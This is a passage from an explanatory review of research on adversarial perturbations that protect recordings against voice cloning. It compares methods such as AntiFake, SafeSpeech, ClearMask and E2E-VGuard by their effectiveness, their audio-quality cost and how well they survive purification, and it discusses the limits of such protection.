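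It also reduced similarity on five zero-shot systems that the team had not used to compute the change. On F5-TTS, similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.094, but on FishSpeech it was still 0.301, above the team's 0.25 threshold for a successful clone.

E2E-VGuard also targets transcription. Commercial services usually accept audio without a transcript and use speech recognition to write one. E2E-VGuard alters the recording to mislead the encoder and make the speech recogniser transcribe a different sentence, so a model fine-tuned on the recording learns to match the wrong words to the sounds. In a test with 36 listeners, clones of unprotected speech always matched the intended text. Clones of protected speech matched it 51% of the time with the version that has no target voice and 8% of the time with the version that has one.

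The team cloned protected speech with commercial services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, whose inner workings they did not know. Average similarity fell from 0.689 to 0.203, which is below 0.25 but close enough that some individual clones probably scored above it. On open zero-shot systems, the version without a target gave similarities of 0.008 to 0.226. The paper describes this version as the best on every system, but its table shows that AntiFake reduced similarity further on Index-TTS, to 0.147 compared with 0.196.

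The E2E-VGuard paper also retested SafeSpeech and found much weaker protection on StyleTTS2, a model both papers fine-tuned. Clones made from SafeSpeech audio had a similarity of −0.011 and a word error rate of 57.7% in the SafeSpeech paper, compared with 0.366 and 5.2% in the retest. On VITS, which both papers also fine-tuned, similarity was about 0.18 both times. The retest used automatic transcripts, which may explain part of the difference, but the results show that a protection's strength can depend heavily on the details of fine-tuning.

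### Live speech and changes without added noise

Computing new protective noise for every recording takes too long for a phone call or a live stream. In *Enkidu*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025) compute one noise pattern per person and repeat it along every recording that person makes. Adding the pattern to a 10-second clip takes about 0.04 seconds. The software first has to learn the pattern from the person's speech, and the team used about 70 clips averaging 5 seconds for this, or nearly six minutes in total.

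Feng and colleagues tested the pattern on the remaining 30 or so clips, using six cloning systems and five verifiers. On average, just under 70% of the clones failed to match the speaker's original voice. All the clips came from one person, so the experiment can't show whether the method works as well for other voices.

*ClearMask* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids adding noise. It first divides the recording into 1,025 frequency bands and removes the 12 whose loss most changes what a cloning system receives. It then alters the texture of the sound with audio-effects software. Finally, it adds an echo shorter than 30 milliseconds, which the ear blends with the original sound. Several encoders guide the last two steps.

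The team tested the changes on three open cloning systems that it had not used to compute them. A verifier rejected 71% to 84% of the clones when the team only removed frequencies, 68% to 82% when it only changed the texture, and 84% to 95% when it only changed the echo. With all three changes, the verifier rejected at least 99.8%.

The team then tried two commercial services, joining protected clips into longer samples. The verifier rejected 99.2% of the clones ElevenLabs made from protected speech and 98.3% of those Play.ht made. When the speech was unprotected, it rejected 1.0% of ElevenLabs' clones and none of Play.ht's. It used a lenient threshold of 0.25, so the clones it rejected were very unlike the speaker. Twenty-eight listeners also compared clones with the real voices, and judged more than 90% of the clones from unprotected speech to be the same or similar, but fewer than 2% of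 those from protected speech.

A live version, LiveMask, learns in advance one set of frequencies to remove and one echo to add for each person, using 150 seconds of speech. It delays the sound by about 30 milliseconds, and the verifier still rejected 98.8% and 97.4% of the commercial clones.

### Speed and strength on four cloning models

Like some earlier methods, Silence-the-Mimic computes a new change for each recording, but it does so in seconds. Xu took five sentences from each of 100 speakers in the VCTK corpus and computed the changes with the encoder from the cloning model under test. This white-box set-up is the easiest case for a protection. Xu then counted how many clones each of three verifiers rejected.

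| Cloning model | Rejected by TitaNet | Rejected by ECAPA-TDNN | Rejected by Pyannote | Predicted audio quality (1–5) | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 96.0% | 95.4% | 68.8% | 3.26 | 1.0 |
| FreeVC | 98.4% | 98.8% | 94.4% | 3.80 | 2.0 |
| QuickVC | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 3.64 | 1.8 |
| TriAAN-VC | 67.8% | 65.6% | 43.4% | 2.86 | 4.0 |

The protection was weak on TriAAN-VC, whose speaker embeddings vary in length. VoiceGuard and three settings of AntiFake were also weak on it, with TitaNet rejecting 67% to 74% of the clones. The comparison does not include clones of unprotected speech, so it is unclear how many of those rejections the protection caused. Some cloning models may make poor clones even of unprotected speech.

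Silence-the-Mimic was up to 45.3 times faster than earlier methods. The largest gap was on QuickVC, where it took 1.76 seconds and VoiceGuard took 79.72. Most of the gain comes from running fewer rounds. When Xu limited AntiFake to the same 80 rounds, Silence-the-Mimic was only 1.59 times faster on average.

Reported speeds also vary between papers. According to Feng and colleagues, VoiceGuard processes audio in less than half its running time, but Xu's computer took 31 to 156 seconds to protect a single sentence with it.

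For a black-box test, Xu computed the changes on three older open systems and then cloned the voices with ElevenLabs. The verifiers rejected an average of 71.5% of the clones made from audio protected by Silence-the-Mimic, compared with 81.8% for AntiFake. Silence-the-Mimic's audio had much better predicted quality, at 3.37 against 2.30. When the fraudster's cloning system is unknown, Silence-the-Mimic's rejection rate is therefore likely to be closer to 70% than to 99%.

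### The price in sound and computing time

The papers measured quality in different ways, so the ratings in this table are only roughly comparable. The AntiFake figures come from later teams that used it as a baseline.

| Method | Computing time | Rating of the protected audio |
|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 203 s per clip | 2.41, by listeners |
| SafeSpeech | 10.6 s for a reusable pattern | 3.19, by 80 listeners |
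| Enkidu | 0.004 s per second of audio, after learning the pattern | 3.01, by software (3.41 unprotected) |
| ClearMask | 60 s per clip | 4.26, by listeners |
| LiveMask | 30-millisecond delay | 3.77, by listeners |
| E2E-VGuard | 98–111 s per clip | 3.52, by 36 listeners (4.79 unprotected) |
| Silence-the-Mimic | 1–4 s per sentence | 2.86–3.80, by software |

The scale in the ClearMask test ran from "very noisy" to "imperceptible noise", which favours methods that add no noise. On an intelligibility measure from 0 to 1, ClearMask's audio scored 0.65, while Silence-the-Mimic's scored between 0.89 and 0.95.

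Listeners can clearly hear the difference in some of these recordings. E2E-VGuard's rating of 3.52 is more than a point below the original speech's. Zhang and colleagues use "imperceptibility" to mean that the change leaves the words intact and the audio usable, though a listener may still be able to tell the two versions apart. An audible difference may be acceptable for a family video but not for a singer or a podcast host.

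The clearest measurement of the trade-off comes from voice anonymisation, which alters speech to hide who is talking. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026) add noise to people's public recordings to stop attackers from using them to identify the same people in anonymised speech. The attacker's equal error rate measures the protection, and a rate of 50% would mean the attacker is guessing.

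| Limit on the noise | Attacker's error rate | Audio quality (maximum 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 14.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 4.48 |
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 4.30 |
| 0.3 | 44.5% | 3.51 |
| Unlimited | 45.1% | 2.55 |

The quietest noise raised the error rate by less than 6 points. Noise loud enough to give strong protection lowered the quality score by about a point, and anything louder spoiled the recording and added almost no protection.

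### Using a perturbation on one's own posts

The code for AntiFake, SafeSpeech, Enkidu and E2E-VGuard is public, so a patient person with some programming experience could protect a recording today. To use WUSTL-CSPL's *AntiFake*, the public code from the Washington University laboratory that built it, the user types commands into a Linux computer with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, downloads several model files separately, and converts the recording to a single channel at 16,000 samples a second, which would by itself spoil music. To save computing power, the published version uses only three of AntiFake's encoders, and the laboratory notes that the choice of encoders affects the strength of the protection.

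AntiFake is also slow. Feng and colleagues found that it takes 28 times the length of the audio to process, so a ten-minute podcast would take nearly five hours. Washington University in St. Louis described it as a tool for short clips, with longer recordings as a later goal.

Newer methods are faster, but mostly on powerful graphics processors. Xu used an Nvidia A100, which is made for data centres. Enkidu suits ordinary devices best because adding its pattern takes about 4 megabytes of memory and is quick even without a graphics processor. LiveMask's designers calculate that it could run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A developer could build an app on either method, but the evidence for Enkidu comes from one voice. No app could protect recordings that other people have already copied.

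### What the designers chose

In all these experiments, the designers chose the cloning models, the verifier and the methods that the imagined opponent would try, and each choice can change the result. Feng and colleagues tested Enkidu on six systems, including two versions of Tacotron 2, a design from 2017. Good results on Tacotron 2 are weak evidence of protection against a current commercial service. The tests on services from ByteDance, Alibaba, MiniMax, ElevenLabs and Play.ht are more useful, but those companies can replace their models at any time.

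The choice of verifier matters as much. In tests of Enkidu, one verifier rejected 97% of the clones on average and another rejected 20% of the same clones. Feng and colleagues attribute the low figure to the second verifier being poor at telling speakers apart. But a protection should work wherever a fraudster tries the clone, including on a poor verifier.

Thresholds also differ between papers. A higher threshold makes a protection look better because the verifier rejects more clones. Xu used thresholds of 0.65 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that scale is cosine similarity rescaled from the range -1 to 1, as is common, the threshold of 0.73 for ECAPA-TDNN corresponds to a cosine of about 0.46. A clone with a cosine of 0.40 would then count as blocked in Xu's test but as successful in the ClearMask test, where the threshold was 0.25.

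Different teams' results for AntiFake show how much these choices can change the measured protection. Its designers reported over 95% protection, and Wang and colleagues found at least 99.8% on three open systems. Xu ran AntiFake for its official 1,000 rounds and found that TitaNet rejected only 51% to 80% of the clones, depending on the cloning model. Xu had adjusted the weight of the penalty to keep the audio reasonably clean, whereas the ClearMask team found that AntiFake gave strong protection but poor audio. Xu and the ClearMask team were each comparing AntiFake with their own method.

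Most of the designers assumed an attacker might try standard clean-up on a recording, and they reported that most of the protection remained. Purification tests by independent teams are harder to pass. Panariello and colleagues warn that designers who also play the attacker may unknowingly test a defence against a weak attack and so overestimate it. Such estimates can become outdated quickly in their own field, voice anonymisation. One anonymisation system had an equal error rate of 30.3% against the 2024 benchmark attack, but only 14.3% against the stronger 2026 benchmark attack.

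## Whether the protection survives

A cloner who gets poor results from a recording may guess that it carries a perturbation and try purifying it before cloning again. Fan and colleagues measured how much protection remains after purification. They applied AntiFake, Attack-VC and VoiceGuard to recordings of the 25 audiobook readers they had already cloned without protection, then purified the protected speech. They cloned the voices again with the same six systems, three for text-to-speech and three for voice conversion, and counted only the clones that had passed at least one of their two verifiers when made from unprotected speech.

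### A purifier built for voice cloning

The table gives the average share of clones that the verifiers accepted. Where there is a range, the two verifiers gave different figures.

| Protection | No purification | Ordinary processing | Best earlier purifier | The team's purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 15–19% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| Attack-VC | 11% | 37–39% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 16–22% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

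Ordinary processing, meaning simple operations such as filtering and smoothing, did almost nothing against AntiFake. The team's own purifier undid most of the protection in all 16 combinations of protection and cloning system, and each verifier accepted at least 62% of the clones.

To defeat the protection, a purifier must remove the perturbation without removing too much of the voice. One earlier purifier, designed for recognising spoken commands, damaged the voice so much that the verifiers accepted only 1% to 4% of the clones made from AntiFake's recordings, fewer than with no purification. The purifier that Fan and colleagues built for cloning did much less harm. Software that predicts listeners' ratings gave clones of its purified speech 3.36 out of 5, compared with 3.42 for clones of clean speech and 3.16 for clones of protected speech.

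Twenty listeners also compared clones with the original speakers, 40 pairs each, and found the clones of purified speech more like the speaker than the clones of protected speech. The listening test matters because both verifiers ran at lenient thresholds. A bank with a strict verifier would accept fewer of these clones than the table suggests, but a relative on the phone has to judge by ear.

The starting figures in the table partly reflect the team's settings, because they adjusted the strength of Attack-VC and VoiceGuard until fewer than 20% of the clones passed. Louder perturbations might have survived purification better, but with worse sound quality.

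A protection might hold up better if its perturbation were designed with the purifier in mind. Fan and colleagues tested this with Attack-VC and one cloning system, using full knowledge of how the purifier worked. One verifier still accepted more than 80% of the clones, compared with 93.5% when the perturbation was designed without considering the purifier. An exact calculation through the purifier needs too much memory, so they approximated it, and a better approximation might produce a stronger perturbation. Panariello and colleagues' warning about designers who work on both attack and defence also applies here, but in the other direction, because Fan and colleagues built the purifier as well as searching for a perturbation that could withstand it.

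### Two systems that AntiFake had not seen

The verifiers accepted an average of 15% to 16% of clones made from audio protected by AntiFake, but the rate varied widely between cloning systems. AntiFake computes its perturbation against four encoders. On the four cloning systems that those encoders cover, the verifiers accepted at most 6% of the clones. On OpenVoice and SeedVC, two voice converters that use other encoders, they accepted 33% to 46%, even without purification.

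Most people who protect a clip are in that second position, since they can't know which system a stranger will use. A cloner who used OpenVoice or SeedVC would have got past AntiFake between a third and nearly half of the time, even without knowing the clip was protected.

Attack-VC and VoiceGuard did worse still on SeedVC, where Fan and colleagues could not make either work even with full knowledge of the system. SeedVC takes some information about the voice from the sound itself as well as from a speaker encoder, so misleading the encoder is not enough. The team left SeedVC out of the averages for these two protections, which makes both look better in the table than they would otherwise.

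### Eighteen newer systems and a noise remover

Jin and colleagues got a more hopeful result with RVCBench. They protected clean audiobook clips with Enkidu, SafeSpeech, a variant of SafeSpeech called SPEC, and POP, an earlier method from the SafeSpeech team, then cloned the voices with 18 open models. SafeSpeech and SPEC were the most effective, lowering similarity on most of the models.

The most affected models included MOSS-TTSD and Spark-TTS, which also did badly when the reference contained plain noise, so part of the effect on them is probably general fragility. A later version that handles noisy references better might also handle protected ones better.

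The team then ran SPEC's recordings through a widely used noise-removal program and cloned the voices again. For some models, the clones came slightly closer to those made from clean speech, but in most cases they remained less similar to the speaker and less natural. Jin and colleagues conclude that simple noise removal is generally not enough to defeat protection.

Read side by side, the two studies seem to disagree about whether protective perturbations work. They differ in several ways at once:

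- Fan and colleagues tested protections published between 2020 and 2023, whereas the ones in RVCBench are mostly newer.
- The cloning systems hardly overlap, and those in RVCBench are more recent on the whole.
- RVCBench reports average similarity, which can fall a long way while many clones still clear a verifier's threshold.
- RVCBench used a general noise remover, while Fan and colleagues built a purifier for this purpose.

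The choice of purifier explains most of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues kept the protections and cloning systems the same and changed only how they treated the recording. Ordinary processing let through 15% to 39% of the clones, which is consistent with the RVCBench result, while the purpose-built purifier let through 66% to 86%.

A third team, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026), tried the same purifier on a protection from RVCBench. *TTS-Guard* is about how the owner of a speech model can prove that someone has stolen it, but for comparison it also measures how well two protections hold up. Purification cut AntiFake's success rate from 97% to 41% and SafeSpeech's from 95% to 49%. SafeSpeech is one of the strongest protections in RVCBench, and ordinary noise removal did not undo a variant of it, but a purifier made for the job removed about half its effect.

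Yue and colleagues had a reason to show other methods failing, because they were comparing them with their own, which kept a rate of 83%. They also report similar falls with a second purifier, SafeEar, but the work they cite for it describes a detector of synthetic speech, so those figures are hard to interpret. The AntiFake result is more convincing because it agrees with the original study. A protection that works 41% of the time fails 59% of the time, which is not far below the 66% to 76% that Fan and colleagues measured with different verifiers.

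Researchers have seldom tested newer protections against a purifier that strong. Xu cites Fan and colleagues' study but tested Silence-the-Mimic only against four ordinary processing steps. *MUTE* (2026) protects recordings against software that animates a face to match someone's speech. Its tests go a little further and include a purifier designed to remove adversarial noise.

*MUTE* reports that its protection survived, though the purifier weakened it more than noise removal did. The score for how well the lips matched the sound, which is higher when protection is weaker, was about 3.4 to 3.5 after the purifier and 1.5 after noise removal. In voice-cloning tests by Fan and colleagues, the same purifier let through only about 40% of clones on average, compared with 71% to 82% for their own purifier. Surviving the purifier used in *MUTE* is therefore weak evidence that the protection would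 survive the best one available.

### Compression, loudspeakers and telephone lines

A cloner rarely gets a clip exactly as its owner saved it. Video sites compress uploads, people forward voice messages, and a phone may record a voice from a television. If this handling destroyed a perturbation, cloners would hardly need purifiers.

Xu tested his own protection method, as did Zhang and colleagues, who designed E2E-VGuard. Xu used FreeVC to clone voices from protected speech and counted how many clones a verifier rejected. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned VITS and GPT-SoVITS on protected speech and measured how similar the clones were to the speaker. Clones of clean speech had similarity scores of 0.710 with VITS and 0.685 with GPT-SoVITS.

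| Treatment of the protected recording | Silence-the-Mimic: clones rejected | E2E-VGuard: similarity on VITS | E2E-VGuard: similarity on GPT-SoVITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 0.113 | 0.074 |
| Sample rate lowered, then restored | 96.2% | 0.115 | 0.195 |
| Frequency filtering | 91.6% | 0.128 | 0.147 |
| MP3 compression | – | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| Neural noise removal | – | 0.261 | 0.243 |

Both protections held up well against ordinary audio processing. Zhang and colleagues tried 13 kinds besides noise removal, including changes of speed and pitch, and similarity never rose above 0.229. The noise remover weakened them more, leaving the VITS clones at 0.261, just above the 0.25 threshold the same team had used for a successful clone when testing SafeSpeech.

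Processing the protected audio restored the clones' intelligibility more readily than their likeness to the speaker. E2E-VGuard is designed to garble a clone's words as well as its voice. When the protected audio was left unprocessed, speech recognition got 97% of the words wrong in VITS clones and 69% in GPT-SoVITS clones. Noise removal lowered these error rates to 34% and 23%, and MP3 compression lowered them to 82% and 42%. Clones of clean speech had error rates of 3% to 8%, but a fraudster who didn't need to sound like a particular person could still make some use of speech at 23%.

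Part of the garbling depends on the cloning service mistranscribing the recording, so Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-SoVITS with correct transcripts. The two versions of E2E-VGuard still kept similarity down to 0.161 and 0.278, with word error rates of 40% and 74%. Most of the voice protection therefore doesn't depend on a wrong transcript.

To test re-recording, the same team played protected clips through a laptop's loudspeaker in a quiet room and recorded them with phones about a metre away. Clones from these recordings had an average similarity of 0.068 and a word error rate of 72.6%, compared with 0.485 and 16.8% for clones from unprotected clips re-recorded the same way. The perturbation survived, but the test used only ten clips in each set-up, one cloning model, and a room with very little background noise. Re-recording also lowered the similarity of clones from unprotected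 speech by 0.2, so it is a poor way to obtain a sample even without protection.

Telephone lines are harder to judge. In the closest test in the table, Xu halved the sample rate to 8,000 a second and then restored it, which removes every frequency above 4,000 hertz, much as an ordinary phone call does. The verifier still rejected 96.2% of the clones. A real call also compresses the voice and may drop parts of it. Jin and colleagues simulated a telephone line in RVCBench, but they sent finished clones through it, so their result concerns how a clone sounds to the person called, not what a line does to a protected voice.

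All of Xu's processing tests used FreeVC, with a perturbation computed on FreeVC's own encoder. Xu did not measure how processing affects the method's weaker protection against ElevenLabs.

### Twenty clips and one failure

Suppose, for illustration, that a protection worked on 95% of clips and that nobody tried to purify them. Someone with 20 protected clips online would have, on average, one on which the protection failed. If the failures are independent, the chance that a cloner can find at least one usable clip is

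$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

so a method that works 95% of the time on each clip would protect this person only 36% of the time. Bringing the cloner's chance below 5% would take a method that works on about 99.7% of clips. At the 81.8% that AntiFake achieved on ElevenLabs in Xu's test, the cloner's chance is about 98%.

The problem comes from how little speech a clone needs. If each of the 20 clips lasts five seconds, the cloner has to find more failures when the cloning system needs more speech. The general formula for the chance of finding at least *k* usable clips is

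$$P(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{20}\binom{20}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,20-j}$$

| Speech the cloner needs | Usable clips needed | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 1 | 64% |
| 10 s | 2 | 26% |
| 15 s | 3 | 8% |
| 20 s | 4 | 2% |

The protection is equally good in every row. A cloner who needed a minute of speech would have almost no chance of succeeding, and one who needed hours could not have used these clips even without protection. The drop in required speech from hours to seconds therefore made protective perturbations less effective against cloning, even where the perturbations themselves did not get worse.

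Assuming that failures are independent probably overstates the cloner's chances. If failure depends on whether the cloner's system uses an unfamiliar encoder, the perturbation is likely to fail on all 20 clips or on none. If failures always came together, the chance of finding a usable clip would be 5%, so the chance for a method like this is between 5% and 64%. But a cloner can switch to another system and try again, and the person who published the clips cannot respond to that.

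With purification, the arithmetic hardly matters. In the table, the lowest average for the purifier by Fan and colleagues is an accepted clone from 66% of purified clips. At that rate, two independent clips would give at least one accepted clone 88% of the time.

The example also assumes that every clip carries a perturbation. Many people's clips could not:

- Recordings from before the first of these methods, in 2020, are clean unless someone has replaced them, and copies may exist that the owner can't reach.
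- Friends, employers, schools and conference organisers post recordings of other people, and few of them would run protective software first.
- A stranger can phone someone and record the answer. LiveMask and Enkidu work fast enough for live speech, but only if the person's phone runs them during the call.

If a few seconds of someone's speech are available without protective noise, an attacker can clone the voice from that clip, and the noise on other clips makes no difference. Protective noise therefore helps most when someone has little speech online and controls nearly all of it, such as a child whose parents protect the family's videos from the start. It does little for a politician or a podcast host, who already has a lot of unprotected speech online.

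### Recordings that cannot be updated

The designer of a perturbation has to choose it before the recording goes online, but anyone can save the clip today and clone from it in five years with whatever cloning systems and purifiers exist by then. The owner can replace the version on their own page with a better-protected one, but not the copies that others have saved.

AntiFake appeared in 2023 and used four encoders. SeedVC appeared in 2024 with a different encoder, and up to 46% of its clones of recordings protected by AntiFake passed. Even without an attack on AntiFake, every clip already protected with its encoders became easier to clone because a new system took in voices differently.

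Panariello and colleagues measured the effect of time more directly in voice anonymisation by testing the same protected recordings against both the 2024 and the 2026 benchmark attacks. The figures are the attacker's equal error rates.

| Limit on the noise | 2024 attack | 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.05 | 36.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 41.2% | 30.6% |
| 0.3 | 46.7% | 44.5% |

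In 2024, noise at the 0.1 limit kept the attacker fairly close to guessing, but two years later the attacker did much better. The loudest setting lost only about two points over the same period, so stronger noise may hold up better over time. But it also lowered the sound quality, so anyone who wants lasting protection has to accept worse sound from the start, without knowing how strong later attacks will be.

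Consent checks have less of this problem. When Speechify found its check too weak, it switched every customer of its API to a stricter one within weeks. A company can also add a new detector to its service overnight and apply it to every clone made from then on. Nobody can update the protective noise in clips that strangers have already saved.

### Raising the cloner's costs

Few designers test their own protection against a purifier strong enough to defeat it, but Panariello and colleagues did. Of the three kinds of purifier they tried, two weakened the perturbation but distorted the speech, so the attacker's error rate stayed between 20% and 22% at the gentler settings, compared with 14.3% without protection. The third removed the protection almost completely at every noise limit up to 0.3.

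They argue that protection remains worthwhile even then, because an attacker who knows about it must spend computing time training and running a purifier. They expect a "cat-and-mouse dynamic" between defenders and attackers to continue.

This is a fair point about an attacker who has to start from nothing. It weakens over time because others can reuse a purifier that one team has trained, and running one takes less computing than training it. The defender needs computing time too. E2E-VGuard would take more than half an hour on a fast graphics card to protect the 20 clips in the example.

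The extra work protection creates matters most to someone who wants many voices and doesn't care whose they are. Suppose a scraper collects one clip from each of 10,000 people, all of whom use a protection that works 95% of the time. Without purification, the scraper gets about 500 usable voices and would have to check the clones to find them. The scraper has no reason to look for a second clip of anyone, unlike a cloner who is after one particular person. Most people online use no protection, so it would be easier to take their voices.

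A scraper could routinely purify every clip. At the rates Fan and colleagues measured, this would recover between 6,600 and 8,600 of the 10,000 voices. The protection therefore deters scrapers only while purifying everything is more trouble than it is worth. That is probably the case now, when few clips carry a perturbation. If many people protected their clips, scrapers would have more reason to purify everything, and protection would be worth less to each person.

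Making voice cloning more laborious does little for someone who fears a particular person, such as an abusive former partner. That person may be willing to spend an evening on a single voice and probably already has recordings of it, made before software could protect them.

Fan and colleagues warn that these methods may give people a false sense of security. If someone would have posted a clip anyway, adding a perturbation does no harm beyond some loss of sound quality. But people who trust the protection may publish speech they would otherwise have kept private. Each new clip is another chance for the protection to fail, and later improvements to the software cannot retract clips already published.
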